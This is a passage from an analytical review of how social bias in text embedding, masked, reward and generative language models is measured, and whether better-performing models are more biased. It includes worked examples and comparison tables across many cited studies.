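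Most of the models that developers use for search probably need less correction than GPT-2. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures on 19 encoders. The best predictor of when cosine does badly was the share of a model's total variance in its most variable dimension. The best alternative beat cosine by an average of only 0.001 in correlation with the correct labels on the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, and by 0.055 on the other nine. Nine of the ten contrastively trained encoders were in the group below 1%, with E5-Mistral as the exception.

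That group includes all-mpnet-base and the two MiniLM models, three of the four models in Uriot's lower cluster. Their low bias scores are therefore unlikely to come from a few dominant dimensions distorting the cosine similarities. A direction common to all the embeddings could still affect the scores, because adding the same vector to every embedding leaves the variance unchanged.

### What the effect size leaves out

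Uniform shrinkage does not change the effect size $d$, but for the same reason $d$ is a poor measure of how large a bias is. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) argue in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* that a score used to rank models should have the same highest and lowest possible values in every model, and should show no bias only if every single word is neutral. Neither of the two quantities in the association test meets both requirements.

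The association of a single word fails the first one. If $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the averages of the two sets of attribute vectors, each scaled to length 1 beforehand, the association is

$$s(w, A, B) = \cos(w, \hat a - \hat b)\,\lVert \hat a - \hat b \rVert$$

An occupation's bias score can't be larger than the distance between the average female and average male vectors, which differs from model to model. If a model's female and male terms lie close together, even the most stereotyped occupation gets a small score. Schröder and colleagues report distances from 0.198 to 5.206 for ten language models. Averages of vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so the researchers probably didn't scale the vectors to that length. The argument still holds, but the published range exaggerates the differences between models.

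The effect size meets the first requirement if the formula uses the population standard deviation, because it then lies between −2 and 2, but it fails the second. Suppose the female jobs are "nurse" and "librarian", with associations of 0.3 and 0.1 with the female terms, and the male jobs are "pilot" and "miner", also with 0.3 and 0.1. Both groups have the same average, so $d$ is 0, although all four jobs lean towards the female terms. *The SAME score* (2022) also warns that a low effect size doesn't guarantee a low bias.

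High values are just as hard to interpret. The effect size reaches its maximum when all the words within a group have the same association, however weak. With only one word per group, $d$ is always 2 or −2. When Ethayarajh and colleagues compared "dog" and "cat" using "womanly" and "manly" as attributes, the two words' associations differed by only 0.001, but $d$ was 2.0. Schröder and colleagues found a less artificial case when they tested two lists of occupations in DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. The list that separated female and male jobs more clearly had the lower effect size, because the associations within each group varied more. They consider the test useful for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring its size.

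### Scores that come from the length of the lists

Uriot's count has a problem of its own. His list has 18 stereotypically female and 30 stereotypically male occupations. If a model places every occupation nearer the female terms, the 18 female ones are on the expected side and the 30 male ones aren't, so the score is

$$\hat p = \frac{18}{18 + 30} = 0.375$$

Uriot published this score, rounded to 0.38, for XLM-RoBERTa, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, the four models that kept every occupation nearer the female terms even when the text described a man. Their score reflects the lengths of the two lists, not how the models rank nurses and miners.

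A model with the opposite distortion would place everything nearer the male terms and score 30/48, or 0.63. That score is just short of statistically significant evidence of a stereotype, but the model would distinguish between occupations no better than one that scores 0.38.

The list of ethnic groups has 19 entries in the poorer half and 15 in the richer half, so the corresponding values are 0.56 and 0.44. Six models score 0.56 for wealth and two score 0.44. Some may have reached these scores in another way, but eight matches among 19 models are unlikely to be a coincidence.

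The four models with 0.38 have no MTEB score, so they didn't affect the correlation with rank, but they weaken Uriot's observation that general language models show little bias. Two of the models with 0.56 for wealth are the MiniLM models at the bottom of the ranking. Without these two, the correlation between MTEB rank and bias falls from 0.79 to 0.65 on the projection score, and from 0.84 to 0.73 on the count. The correlation is still clear, and only part of the drop is due to the measure, because leaving out the two lowest-ranked models would weaken most correlations.

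### A change in bias that depended on the geometry

The recruitment study by Yadav is the best example of the problem in current sentence embedding models. She tested LaBSE and five multilingual E5 models on Bias-in-Bios and StereoSet. The Bias-in-Bios test set contains 99,000 short biographies of people in 28 professions. For each profession, she averaged the cosine similarity between every biography of a man and every biography of a woman, and interpreted a lower average as more bias. On StereoSet, her score is the average similarity of the stereotyped continuations to their context minus that of the anti-stereotyped ones.

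| Model | Bias-in-Bios average cosine | StereoSet, profession | StereoSet, race | StereoSet, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-Base | 0.776 | 0.0018 | 0.0094 (significant) | −0.0017 |
| E5-Base after classification training | 0.764 | −0.0002 | 0.0135 | 0.0142 |
| E5-Base after distillation | 0.599 | 0.0129 (significant) | −0.0004 | 0.0132 (significant) |

Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, lowered the average bias score on Bias-in-Bios by 0.177. The score fell in all 28 professions (p < 0.00000001). But when Yadav subtracted the average vector or removed the leading directions of the space, the difference became unstable and sometimes changed sign. The low p-value does not rule out this problem, because a change in the geometry of the whole space would also shift the scores for all professions in the same direction.

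The measure makes scores hard to compare across models because it has no control group. A model that gives a cosine of 0.60 to every pair of biographies, whatever the gender, looks more biased than one that gives 0.78 to mixed pairs and 0.85 to same-gender pairs. LaBSE had the lowest average of the six models, 0.383, but Yadav rightly declines to call it the most biased. Comparing mixed pairs with same-gender pairs would have removed most of the effect of a model's general level of similarity.

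She also corrected a statistical mistake in her first analysis, which had treated every pair of biographies as a separate observation. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women there are 100 million pairs but only 20,000 biographies, and each biography appears in 10,000 pairs. Treating the pairs as separate gave a difference of 0.0046 between two models a p-value of practically zero. The corrected test compares the 28 professions, and she calculates the confidence intervals for single professions by resampling whole biographies.

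StereoSet only partly supports her conclusion about distillation. The profession and gender scores rose, but the race score fell from a significant 0.0094 to about zero. Classification training raised the gender score slightly more than distillation did, although the result wasn't significant. She also tested whether each score differs from zero, not whether two models differ from each other.

StereoSet also depends on geometry, because a difference between two cosines depends on scale. If the Bias-in-Bios averages serve as rough baselines, the range above the baseline grew from 0.224 to 0.401, a factor of 1.8. Scaling the original profession score of 0.0018 by that factor would give about 0.003, far below the measured 0.0129. Distillation therefore probably did strengthen stereotypes about professions in this model, but the large drop on Bias-in-Bios is little evidence about this.

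### How much of the correlation this can explain

Defenders of Uriot's finding can point out that his projection score and his count agreed closely, even though only the projection score is unaffected by where the zero point lies. They can also cite his AUC threshold of 0.8, which would remove the cases in which a low score means nothing if it were applied before comparing the models. But Uriot calculates the correlation without excluding any models.

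What counts as bias also depends on how the vectors are used. If a stereotype is present in the vectors but doesn't show up in their cosine similarities, it won't affect a search engine that ranks by cosine. The raw score is therefore the relevant one for search, and a model that represents gender too poorly to rank nurses by it really is less biased in that use. A classifier trained on the vectors can pick up differences in any direction, including those that barely affect the cosines, so whitened scores may be a better indicator of the risk of bias in classifiers.

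The measurement problem therefore weakens Uriot's finding but doesn't refute it. The low scores of the weakest models contribute a good deal to the correlation, and the problem makes those scores hard to interpret. But it doesn't explain why the projection score also rises with rank among the nine models in the upper cluster, which all have contrastive training and reasonably good vectors.

### What a fair comparison needs

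A study of several model generations should first show that its test works equally well on all of them. This requires an AUC, or a similar check, for each model and concept, ideally on terms not used to define the direction. *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect* adds a check of general quality, which compares a model's cosines with human similarity ratings and is reported next to the bias score. Every test should also include harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words. If these grow as fast as the social associations from one generation to the next, the newer models may just be easier to measure. If the social associations grow faster, that is stronger evidence that bias has increased.

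The study also needs a measure of size, such as the gap in cosines after correction for each model's baseline, alongside a scale-free score such as $d$ or the correlation with ratings. More elaborate methods don't remove this need. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes each sentence by its cosines to 1,000 fixed anchor sentences, then compares a fine-tuned model with its original version. On two of three benchmarks, this method was better than a SEAT-based score at identifying the versions that had become more biased, for all three model families. But the shared component from the earlier example would shrink all differences between these cosines by a factor of five, so the method is safer for comparing versions of one model than for comparing unrelated models.

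The researchers must also say what an unbiased model would look like. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) defines bias as a departure from a reference that the researcher must choose, such as equal association with both genders or the actual share of women in each occupation. A model that reproduces employment statistics exactly is biased by the first standard and unbiased by the second. With equality as the reference, the paper's score for two groups with associations $x$ and $y$ is $|x - y|/(x + y)$. This score is also sensitive to anisotropy, since cosines of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.5, while the shifted values of 0.92 and 0.84 give 0.05.

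The conclusion is about models, so its certainty depends on how many independent models are tested. Thousands of sentence pairs can't make up for a small sample of models. Testing several models from each family, with no large gap in quality between older and newer ones, would let researchers check whether bias rises with performance within families as well as across them.

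## Whether the correlation appears in other models and benchmarks

If better models are generally more biased, the correlation should hold beyond Uriot's 13 models, MTEB and his word lists. The three views predict different results when these change. If models learn stereotypes as part of learning meaning, bias should rise with quality on any test of widely shared stereotypes. If training data and objectives set the level of bias, the relationship should differ between model families, and between stereotypes that developers try to remove and those they ignore. If bias scores aren't comparable, the result should depend mainly on the choice of test.

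### Search accuracy and gendered word forms

The best comparison for newer embedding models is the hiring benchmark that Jouanneau and colleagues at the freelancing platform Malt published in November 2026. It contains 4,019 synthetic freelancer profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch, 200 short search queries and 200 longer project briefs. An LLM rated how well every profile fits every query and brief. On a sample of 80 pairs, its ratings agreed with those of three people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

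The dataset also contains 669 "counterfactual twins", copies of profiles that differ from the originals only in grammatical gender. For example, "un consultant expérimenté" becomes "une consultante expérimentée". The program ranks the original and the twin separately against the same competitors. Because the original and the twin have identical qualifications, a fair model would give them the same position.

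One measure of fairness is the stability of the top ten. Among the cases in which at least one of the two versions reaches the top ten, it is the share in which both do. Another measure, the rank-biserial correlation (RBC), shows whether the changes in position favour one gender. It orders the changes by size, gives the smallest a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2 and so on, and compares the total weight of the changes that favour the feminine version, $W_f$, with the total for the masculine version, $W_m$:

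$$\mathrm{RBC} = \frac{W_f - W_m}{W_f + W_m}$$

Suppose the masculine version ranks 40, 30 and 10 places higher in three cases, and the feminine version ranks 20 places higher in a fourth. The first three cases have weights of 4, 3 and 1, and the fourth has a weight of 2, so the RBC is (2 − 8)/10 = −0.6. An RBC of −1 means that every change favours the masculine version.

In English and Dutch, the top ten was perfectly stable for every model, and positions changed by less than one place on average. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the English twins differ from the originals by only a few pronouns. The table therefore shows averages for French, Spanish and German. Accuracy is nDCG@10, and one-sidedness is the absolute value of the RBC.

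| Model | Parameters (millions) | MTEB score | Accuracy, briefs | Accuracy, short queries | Top-ten stability, briefs | One-sidedness, briefs | One-sidedness, short queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLX Embed | 596 | 65.4 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 596 | 64.7 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Arctic Embed v2, large | 568 | 58.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
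| BGE-m3 | 568 | 54.6 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Arctic Embed, small | 33 | 39.8 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Arctic Embed, large | 335 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Arctic Embed, medium | 109 | 39.3 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| E5, large | 560 | 38.5 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| E5, base | 278 | 37.7 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| E5, small | 118 | 36.3 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
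| Nomic Embed v2 | 475 | None | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Jouanneau and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks are not enough for choosing a recruitment model. Over the ten models with an MTEB score, the rank correlation between MTEB and accuracy is 0.83 for briefs and 0.34 for short queries. MTEB and accuracy diverge more for two Arctic models than they do overall. Arctic Embed v2 is the most accurate model on briefs, although it scores six to seven points below PPLX Embed and Qwen3 on MTEB. The older large Arctic model comes second on short queries with an MTEB score of only 39.7.

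The results support neither the hypothesis that larger models learn to ignore superficial signs of gender nor the hypothesis that they learn to use them more effectively. The rank correlation between number of parameters and one-sidedness on briefs is −0.19, and two models with 568 million parameters, Arctic Embed v2 and BGE-m3, score 0.09 and 0.39.

MTEB scores give a clearer result, opposite to Uriot's. Models with higher scores tend to favour one gender less, with rank correlations between score and one-sidedness of −0.71 for briefs and −0.82 for short queries. Most of this comes from the three E5 models, which have the lowest MTEB scores and strongly favour masculine profiles on briefs. Without them, the correlations over the remaining seven models are −0.18 and −0.50, which could easily be due to chance. Removing the E5 models also reverses the correlation between MTEB score and top-ten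 stability on briefs, from 0.52 to −0.43.

Some of the fairness scores may also be misleading. Jouanneau and colleagues warn that the older Arctic models, which focus on English, may look stable in French or Spanish because they barely register the gendered forms. Similarly, Uriot's weakest models may have low scores because they represent gender poorly.

The direction of the bias can depend on query length. In French and Spanish, Qwen3 slightly favours feminine profiles on short queries and masculine profiles on briefs. In French, the large E5 model's RBC goes from −0.56 on short queries to −0.96 on briefs.

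These results rule out the broad claim that a model with a better MTEB score is more biased in every respect, but they don't refute Uriot's finding. A model that represents meaning well should be less affected by gendered endings, even if it places "nurse" close to "she". A model could also rank feminine profiles higher for some jobs and lower for others, and these differences would partly cancel out in the RBC.

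### Disagreement about which jobs are female

The nine models in *Bias in Text Embedding Models* only partly agree on which jobs are stereotypically female. If better models reproduced shared stereotypes more accurately, they should at least agree on this. For about 60 occupations, the researchers subtracted the similarity to "man" from the similarity to "woman", and did the same with "boy" and "girl". Most models placed nurses, housekeepers or secretaries nearer the female words, and captains or managers nearer the male ones.

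The largest exceptions are two general language models that were not specifically trained to produce embeddings. Llama 2 70B placed all the occupations nearer the female words, while BERT-large placed most of them nearer the male ones. Llama 2 also ordered the occupations unusually, with construction worker and supervisor among the most female. A shift of the whole space could put most or all occupations on one side, but it would not change their order.

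OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 also placed most jobs, including CEO, closer to the female words. But it ranked the jobs in a conventional order, with homemaker, socialite and nurse at the female end and manager at the male end. The Chinese-language version of a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence placed "sheriff" among the most female jobs, but English words are a poor test of that version.

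This fits the idea that stereotypes become clearer as models represent meaning better, since the least conventional orders come from models not trained for similarity. But the study doesn't measure performance, so it can't show a correlation. It also compares raw cosine gaps across models. These gaps run from about −0.02 to 0.02 in Voyage AI's model and from about −0.2 to 0.5 in msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5. The researchers interpret the narrower range as weaker bias, but it would also appear in a model whose cosines are all close together.

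### Masked language models and two stereotype tests

Many sentence embedding models start from a masked language model such as BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. In *A Predictive Factor Analysis of Social Biases and Task-Performance*, Zhou, Camacho-Collados and Bollegala (2023) compared 39 masked language models. They measured performance after further training on GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, and on TweetEval, a set of seven tweet-classification tasks.

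For bias, they used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar test with nine kinds of stereotype. The score is again the percentage of pairs in which a model prefers the stereotyped sentence, with 50 as neutral. These are the correlations between performance and bias, first as Pearson and then as rank correlations:

| Performance measure | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs bias |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.24, 0.29 |
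| TweetEval | 0.34, 0.30 | 0.19, 0.21 |

All the correlations are positive, as in Uriot's study, but only those between GLUE and StereoSet are statistically significant. A Pearson correlation of 0.38 means that GLUE scores account for about 15% of the variation in bias.

The difference between the two bias tests could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues excluded five models from the performance tests because of unusually poor results. With the remaining 34, the true correlation with GLUE could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.64 for StereoSet and from −0.10 to 0.54 for CrowS-Pairs. Which models count as "better" also depends heavily on the benchmark, since GLUE and TweetEval have a Pearson correlation of only 0.23.

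Multilingual models may contribute to the correlation. On average, they scored 50.3 for bias on CrowS-Pairs and 52.1 on StereoSet, compared with 54.2 and 56.1 for general-purpose English models. They also scored lower on GLUE, at 71.7 against 79.6. Zhou and colleagues suggest that training on many languages exposes a model to more cultures and may reduce its stereotypes. But both bias tests are in English, so a multilingual model may have learned fewer English stereotypes because it learned less English. It may also be too weak in English to distinguish the test sentences reliably, which would also give a score near 50.

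To find out what determines bias, the researchers described each model by 30 features and trained a regression model to predict its bias scores. The features explained 59% of the variation in CrowS-Pairs bias and 65% in StereoSet bias. Removing the features for training objectives made the predictions worse than guessing the average. The most important single feature was the number of parameters for CrowS-Pairs and tokenization, the method of splitting text into tokens, for StereoSet.

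This supports the view that training choices matter, but the analysis can't isolate their effects. The main regression covers only about twenty models and has more features than models. The features also vary together. For instance, BERT and RoBERTa differ in tokenization, training data and training objectives, so tokenization may look important only because it identifies the model family.

### Fewer errors, but a larger stereotyped share

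Zhou and colleagues contradict themselves about model size, describing models with more than 100 million parameters as more biased in one passage and larger models as less biased in another. The first claim comes from a table that averages only the five highest scores in each size group. This favours groups with more models, because the top five of 21 medium-sized models can be more extreme than the top five of six small ones. Averaging all models on CrowS-Pairs gives similar scores of 54.4 for small models, 53.3 for medium and 53.6 for large.

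Comparisons within a model family are more informative because the models have more in common. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (Tal, Magar and Schwartz, 2022) tested eight models of different sizes from the RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5 families on Winogender, a set of sentences in which a pronoun refers either to someone with a given occupation or to another person. In one example, an engineer tells a client that "she" needs more time for a project. A model that associates engineers with men may wrongly link "she" to the client. Each sentence has a twin in which only the pronoun's gender differs, so a model unaffected by gender should give the same answer to both.

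In all three families, larger models were more accurate and gave the same answer to both twins more often. But a larger share of their errors were stereotyped, meaning that the model failed only on the twin whose pronoun contradicted the stereotype. From the smallest to the largest model, this share rose from 17% to 41% in DeBERTa, from 11% to 21% in RoBERTa and from 9% to 16% in T5. Errors only on the twin that fits the stereotype fell to 1% or less of all errors.

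Both results can hold even if the stereotype itself doesn't change. Suppose the sentence provides evidence of strength $c$ for the right answer, the stereotype has strength $s$, and random noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of an error is

$$P(\text{error}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c - s}{\sigma}\right) \text{ or } \Phi\!\left(-\frac{c + s}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first version applies when the stereotype favours the wrong answer and the second when it favours the right one. Let $c$ be 1 and $s$ be 0.3 in both models, and let the larger model have half the noise of the smaller one. Each model reads 1,000 sentences of each kind.

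| | Small model (σ = 1) | Large model (σ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors when the stereotype favours the wrong answer | 242 | 81 |
| Errors when the stereotype favours the right answer | 97 | 5 |
| All errors | 339 | 86 |
| Share of errors that follow the stereotype | 71% | 94% |

The larger model makes about a third as many stereotyped errors as the smaller one and eliminates almost all other errors, so nearly all the errors that remain are stereotyped. The share of stereotyped errors rises because random errors fall faster, not because the association has grown.

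Tal and colleagues also used a test with no right answer. They gave the RoBERTa and T5 models sentences of the form "___ worked as a nurse" and compared the probabilities of "she" and "he" in the blank, after correcting for how likely each pronoun is without the occupation. The average preference for the stereotyped pronoun was stronger in larger models. This score comes closer to measuring the size of the association than the share of errors does, because it compares probabilities. However, the test covered only five models.

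The tests differ in whether the text contains information about gender, which helps reconcile their findings. A better model makes better use of this information when it is present, but without it can only reproduce the pattern in its training data more clearly. Uriot's higher-ranked models behaved similarly, showing more bias when there was no context but responding more reliably when a sentence stated the person's gender.

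### Stereotypes that training reduces

Reward models score an LLM's answers so that further training can make good answers more likely. They offer another test of whether quality and bias rise together, although they don't produce vectors for comparison. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) compared 24 models that have published scores on RewardBench, which tests whether a model scores the better of two answers higher. Thirteen are dedicated reward models, and the other 11 are language models trained directly on human preferences, from which researchers can also derive scores.

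One bias measure uses Winogender sentences and shows how strongly a model favours male or female pronouns overall. The others use StereoSet and show how often a model scores an anti-stereotyped sentence above a stereotyped one. These are the rank correlations with RewardBench:

| Measure | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the preference for one gender | −0.09 | −0.27 |
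| Avoidance of gender stereotypes | −0.37 | 0.18 |
| Avoidance of racial stereotypes | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Avoidance of religious stereotypes | 0.52 | 0.70 |

The value of −0.09 means that better reward models don't favour one gender more or less strongly than worse ones. This measure doesn't test for stereotypes, because a model that always favours "he" gets a high score whether the sentence is about a surgeon or a nurse. The result for gender stereotypes is closer to Uriot's question. Better models avoid stereotypes somewhat less, but the correlation isn't significant, and it disappears among dedicated reward models.

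For race and religion, better models show less stereotyping, a significant relationship in the opposite direction to Uriot's finding. Ghazaryan and Dönmez think that current preference data reduce racial and religious stereotypes but not stereotypes about gender and occupations. Of the 16 dedicated reward models in their wider sample, 12 significantly favour gender stereotypes and none significantly favours anti-stereotypes. For race, seven favour stereotypes and seven favour anti-stereotypes.

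The correlations for race and religion also fall to about zero within families of models that share a base model (−0.06 and −0.01), so better scores don't seem to reduce stereotyping by themselves. Some families have both better scores and less stereotyping, perhaps because of the data their developers used. These results fit the view that training choices determine the level of bias, and they show that the relationship between scores and bias can differ between stereotypes.

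The measured bias also depends on the test design. ArmoRM-8B has almost no overall preference for male or female pronouns, but it scores the stereotyped sentence higher in about two thirds of the gender pairs from StereoSet. InternLM2-7B scored the anti-stereotyped sentence higher in 59% of all StereoSet pairs, but in only 45% when the researchers added an instruction to continue the text. This small change in the prompt reversed the apparent direction of the model's bias.

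### Newer and larger generative models

Many of the models in these comparisons are several years old. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 recent LLMs write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages for *StereoTales*. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and other LLMs extracted further attributes from the story. The researchers counted an association if an attribute was at least twice as common as usual among characters with the specified attribute and the difference was statistically significant. Paid participants in the UK then rated whether the associations reinforce harmful stereotypes.

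All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 in MiniMax M2.5 to 45 in Gemini 3 Flash. All of them tended to give non-binary characters jobs in the arts, and 12 made characters who work in business, finance or law disproportionately Jewish. Model size made no detectable difference. The median number of harmful associations was 34 for small models, 30 for medium models and 33 for large models.

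Across 21 models, those with higher ratings on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers, tended to produce more harmful associations (rank correlation 0.48). This is in the same direction as Uriot's result, but better models may also write more detailed characters, which would make every kind of association easier to detect. To check this, Le Jeune and colleagues would have to test whether harmless associations also become more common as the rating rises.

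Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7% on BBQ, a multiple-choice test about people from different groups, but Claude Opus 4.6 still produced harmful associations in its stories. As with Winogender and the fill-in sentences, a model can do well on questions that have a right answer and still follow stereotypes when there isn't one.

Both older and newer language models also show bias on stereotypes from outside Europe and North America. For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,163 stereotypes from 107 volunteers in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, then used an LLM and human reviewers to expand them into more than 5,000 pairs. Nine of 11 models released between 2019 and 2024 significantly favoured the stereotypes, in 63% to 78% of pairs. These results don't show that newer models are more biased than older ones.

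### Results across studies

Across these studies, better models tend to show more bias on tests where the stereotype is the only basis for an answer, and less on tests where better understanding leads to the right answer. The main exceptions are racial and religious stereotypes in reward models and the link between women and pleasant words in CLIP models, both of which weaken as performance improves. Neither exception concerns the link between gender and occupations, where Uriot's result was clearest. The table lists the main comparisons as rank correlations unless otherwise stated.

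| Study | Models | Performance measure | Bias measure | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uriot | 13 sentence embedding models | MTEB rank | Agreement with human stereotypes about gender, age and wealth | More bias in better models (0.79) |
| Jouanneau and colleagues | 10 sentence embedding models | MTEB score | One-sided changes in ranking on briefs | Less bias in better models (−0.71), mostly because of the E5 family |
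| *Bias in Text Embedding Models* | 9 embedding and language models | None | Cosine gap between female and male words | Not tested |
| Zhou and colleagues | 34 masked language models | GLUE | Preference for stereotyped sentences | More bias on StereoSet (0.49), not significant on CrowS-Pairs (0.29) |
| Tal and colleagues | 8 masked language models | Size and Winogender accuracy | Errors about pronouns, and choice of pronoun in a blank | Fewer gender errors but a larger stereotyped share, and more bias in the blanks |
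| Ghate and colleagues | 131 CLIP models | VTAB+ | Women closer to pleasant words than men, text only | Weaker association in better models (−0.27) |
| Ghazaryan and Dönmez | 24 reward models | RewardBench | Preference for one gender, and avoidance of stereotypes | None for gender preference (−0.09), less stereotyping on race and religion |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | 21 generative models | Arena rating | Number of harmful associations in stories | More in better models (0.48) |

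## Whether encoded bias changes search results and rankings

An association between "nurse" and "she" affects people who search for information or apply for a job only if it changes which documents or candidates rank highest. Uriot's finding that higher-ranked models tend to contain more of these associations matters less if such changes are rare, and more if better models also pass more of the associations on to search results and rankings.

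### Word embeddings inside larger systems

The best-known evidence for doubting that encoded bias carries over to applications comes from Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word embeddings with word2vec and fastText (a similar method that also uses pieces of words), measured the effect size $d$, and then trained separate systems that used the vectors. These systems either decided which person a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. Application bias was the gap between groups in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are right) or recall (the share of true cases it finds).

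The researchers used two methods to make the original embeddings more or less biased. One removed some stereotyped or anti-stereotyped sentences from the training text. The other moved the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" away from "housekeeper" or pulling the two together. After each change, they measured $d$ and application bias again.

$d$ and application bias did not rise and fall together in every setting. For pronouns, they correlated moderately with word2vec but not with fastText. For recall in English hate speech detection, the correlation was positive when the researchers moved the vectors and negative when they removed sentences, so there was no overall relationship. The Spanish results showed no overall positive correlation either. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore advise developers to measure bias in the application itself.

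### Matching the test to the task

The association tests in that study compared career, mathematics and science with family and the arts, while the pronoun sentences were about occupations such as physician and secretary. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues considered these topics a close match, but Katô and Miyao (2024) disagreed. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings, using test words from the application's data. The table shows the range of rank correlations between $d$ and the measures of application bias.

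| Application | Words from the application's data | Standard test words |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| Pronouns, fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.23 to 0.24 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For pronouns, the correlation can be strong or absent depending on the choice of words. But Katô and Miyao also used the matching words to decide which vectors to change. The high correlations show that moving the occupation words' vectors changes both scores, but $d$ may not predict differences between independently trained models. An embedding with a $d$ of 0 still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.

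Even with matching words, the association test still didn't predict results in hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. The classifier has to consider the rest of the tweet, while the association test compares only single words.

Results for newer language models are also mixed. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) cites weak correlations between bias in the model and bias in the task in studies that fine-tuned a model for a task, and stronger ones in studies that used prompts or had the model write summaries. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the disagreement to researchers measuring the two kinds of bias with different metrics.

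### Ranking by cosine similarity

Search uses sentence embeddings more directly than any of these tasks. A simple classifier scores a document vector $x$ by computing $w \cdot x$, with weights $w$ learned from labelled examples. Training can produce weights that ignore gender, or that exaggerate it if the labels are biased. A search engine computes $q \cdot x$, where $q$ is the query's vector, and has no further training step that could correct $q$.

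Suppose two versions of a document, $f$ and $m$, differ only in whether they describe a woman or a man. If all the vectors have length 1, the difference between their scores is

$$q \cdot f - q \cdot m = \cos(q, f) - \cos(q, m) = s(q, \{f\}, \{m\})$$

The ranking gap is the association $s$ from the association test, with the query as the target and the two documents as the attributes, so a test that uses the real queries and documents measures the gap directly. A test with "nurse" and "she" is only a proxy, because most documents contain much more than a gendered word.

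Small differences in similarity scores can matter when only the top results count. Suppose the cosines between a job advertisement and the applicants' résumés follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, and names from one of two equally large groups add 0.005. If the employer considers only the top 10%, that includes about 12.2% of the favoured group and 7.8% of the other. A better model might separate strong and weak applicants more clearly. If it doubled the standard deviation to 0.04 and the names still added 0.005, the shares would be 11.1% and 8.9%. A model can therefore rank applicants more fairly than another model with the same gender or race association.

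*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traced how gender reaches the score in five small retrieval models, using 118 search queries and documents in male, female and neutral versions. The gender signal was already present in the input vectors of words such as "he" and "she". It reached the final vector mainly through a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. The same heads also responded to words that the document shared with the query, so the models process gender and relevance partly in the same heads.

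### Associations and retrieval in image-text models

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model's associations match its search results when it ranks by its own vectors. They tested a small and a large version of OpenAI's CLIP, and Salesforce's BLIP-2.

One experiment used 1,000 face images for each of six groups, such as Black women and Asian men. The researchers compared each image's average cosine similarity to 25 very positive words with its average similarity to 25 very negative ones. They then retrieved the 500 words closest to the image from a list of about 20,000, each placed in a neutral sentence, and averaged people's ratings of how pleasant those words are. A high rank correlation between these two measures means that images with more negative associations tend to retrieve more negative words.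 Other experiments used text to search for images, or counted how often each group appeared in the results.

Across 114 analyses, the correlation averaged 0.83. Of these, 42 were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant images retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments on social bias each averaged between 0.78 and 0.91, so the baseline checks don't explain the high overall average.

Much of the agreement is expected, since the same cosines determine both scores. The correlation still varied between groups, and when BLIP-2 searched for images with text, it was 0.86 for White women and 0.51 for Asian men. A high correlation means that a cosine-based bias score predicts cosine-based retrieval when the two use similar content. The researchers calculated each correlation within a single group, so it doesn't measure how differently a model treats two groups.

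### Résumé screening with three highly ranked models

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested ranking in a more realistic setting, résumé screening. They used E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, the open models with at least a billion parameters that scored highest on MTEB's retrieval tasks in April 2024. They tested these models on 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions for nine occupations, including chief executives and secondary school teachers.

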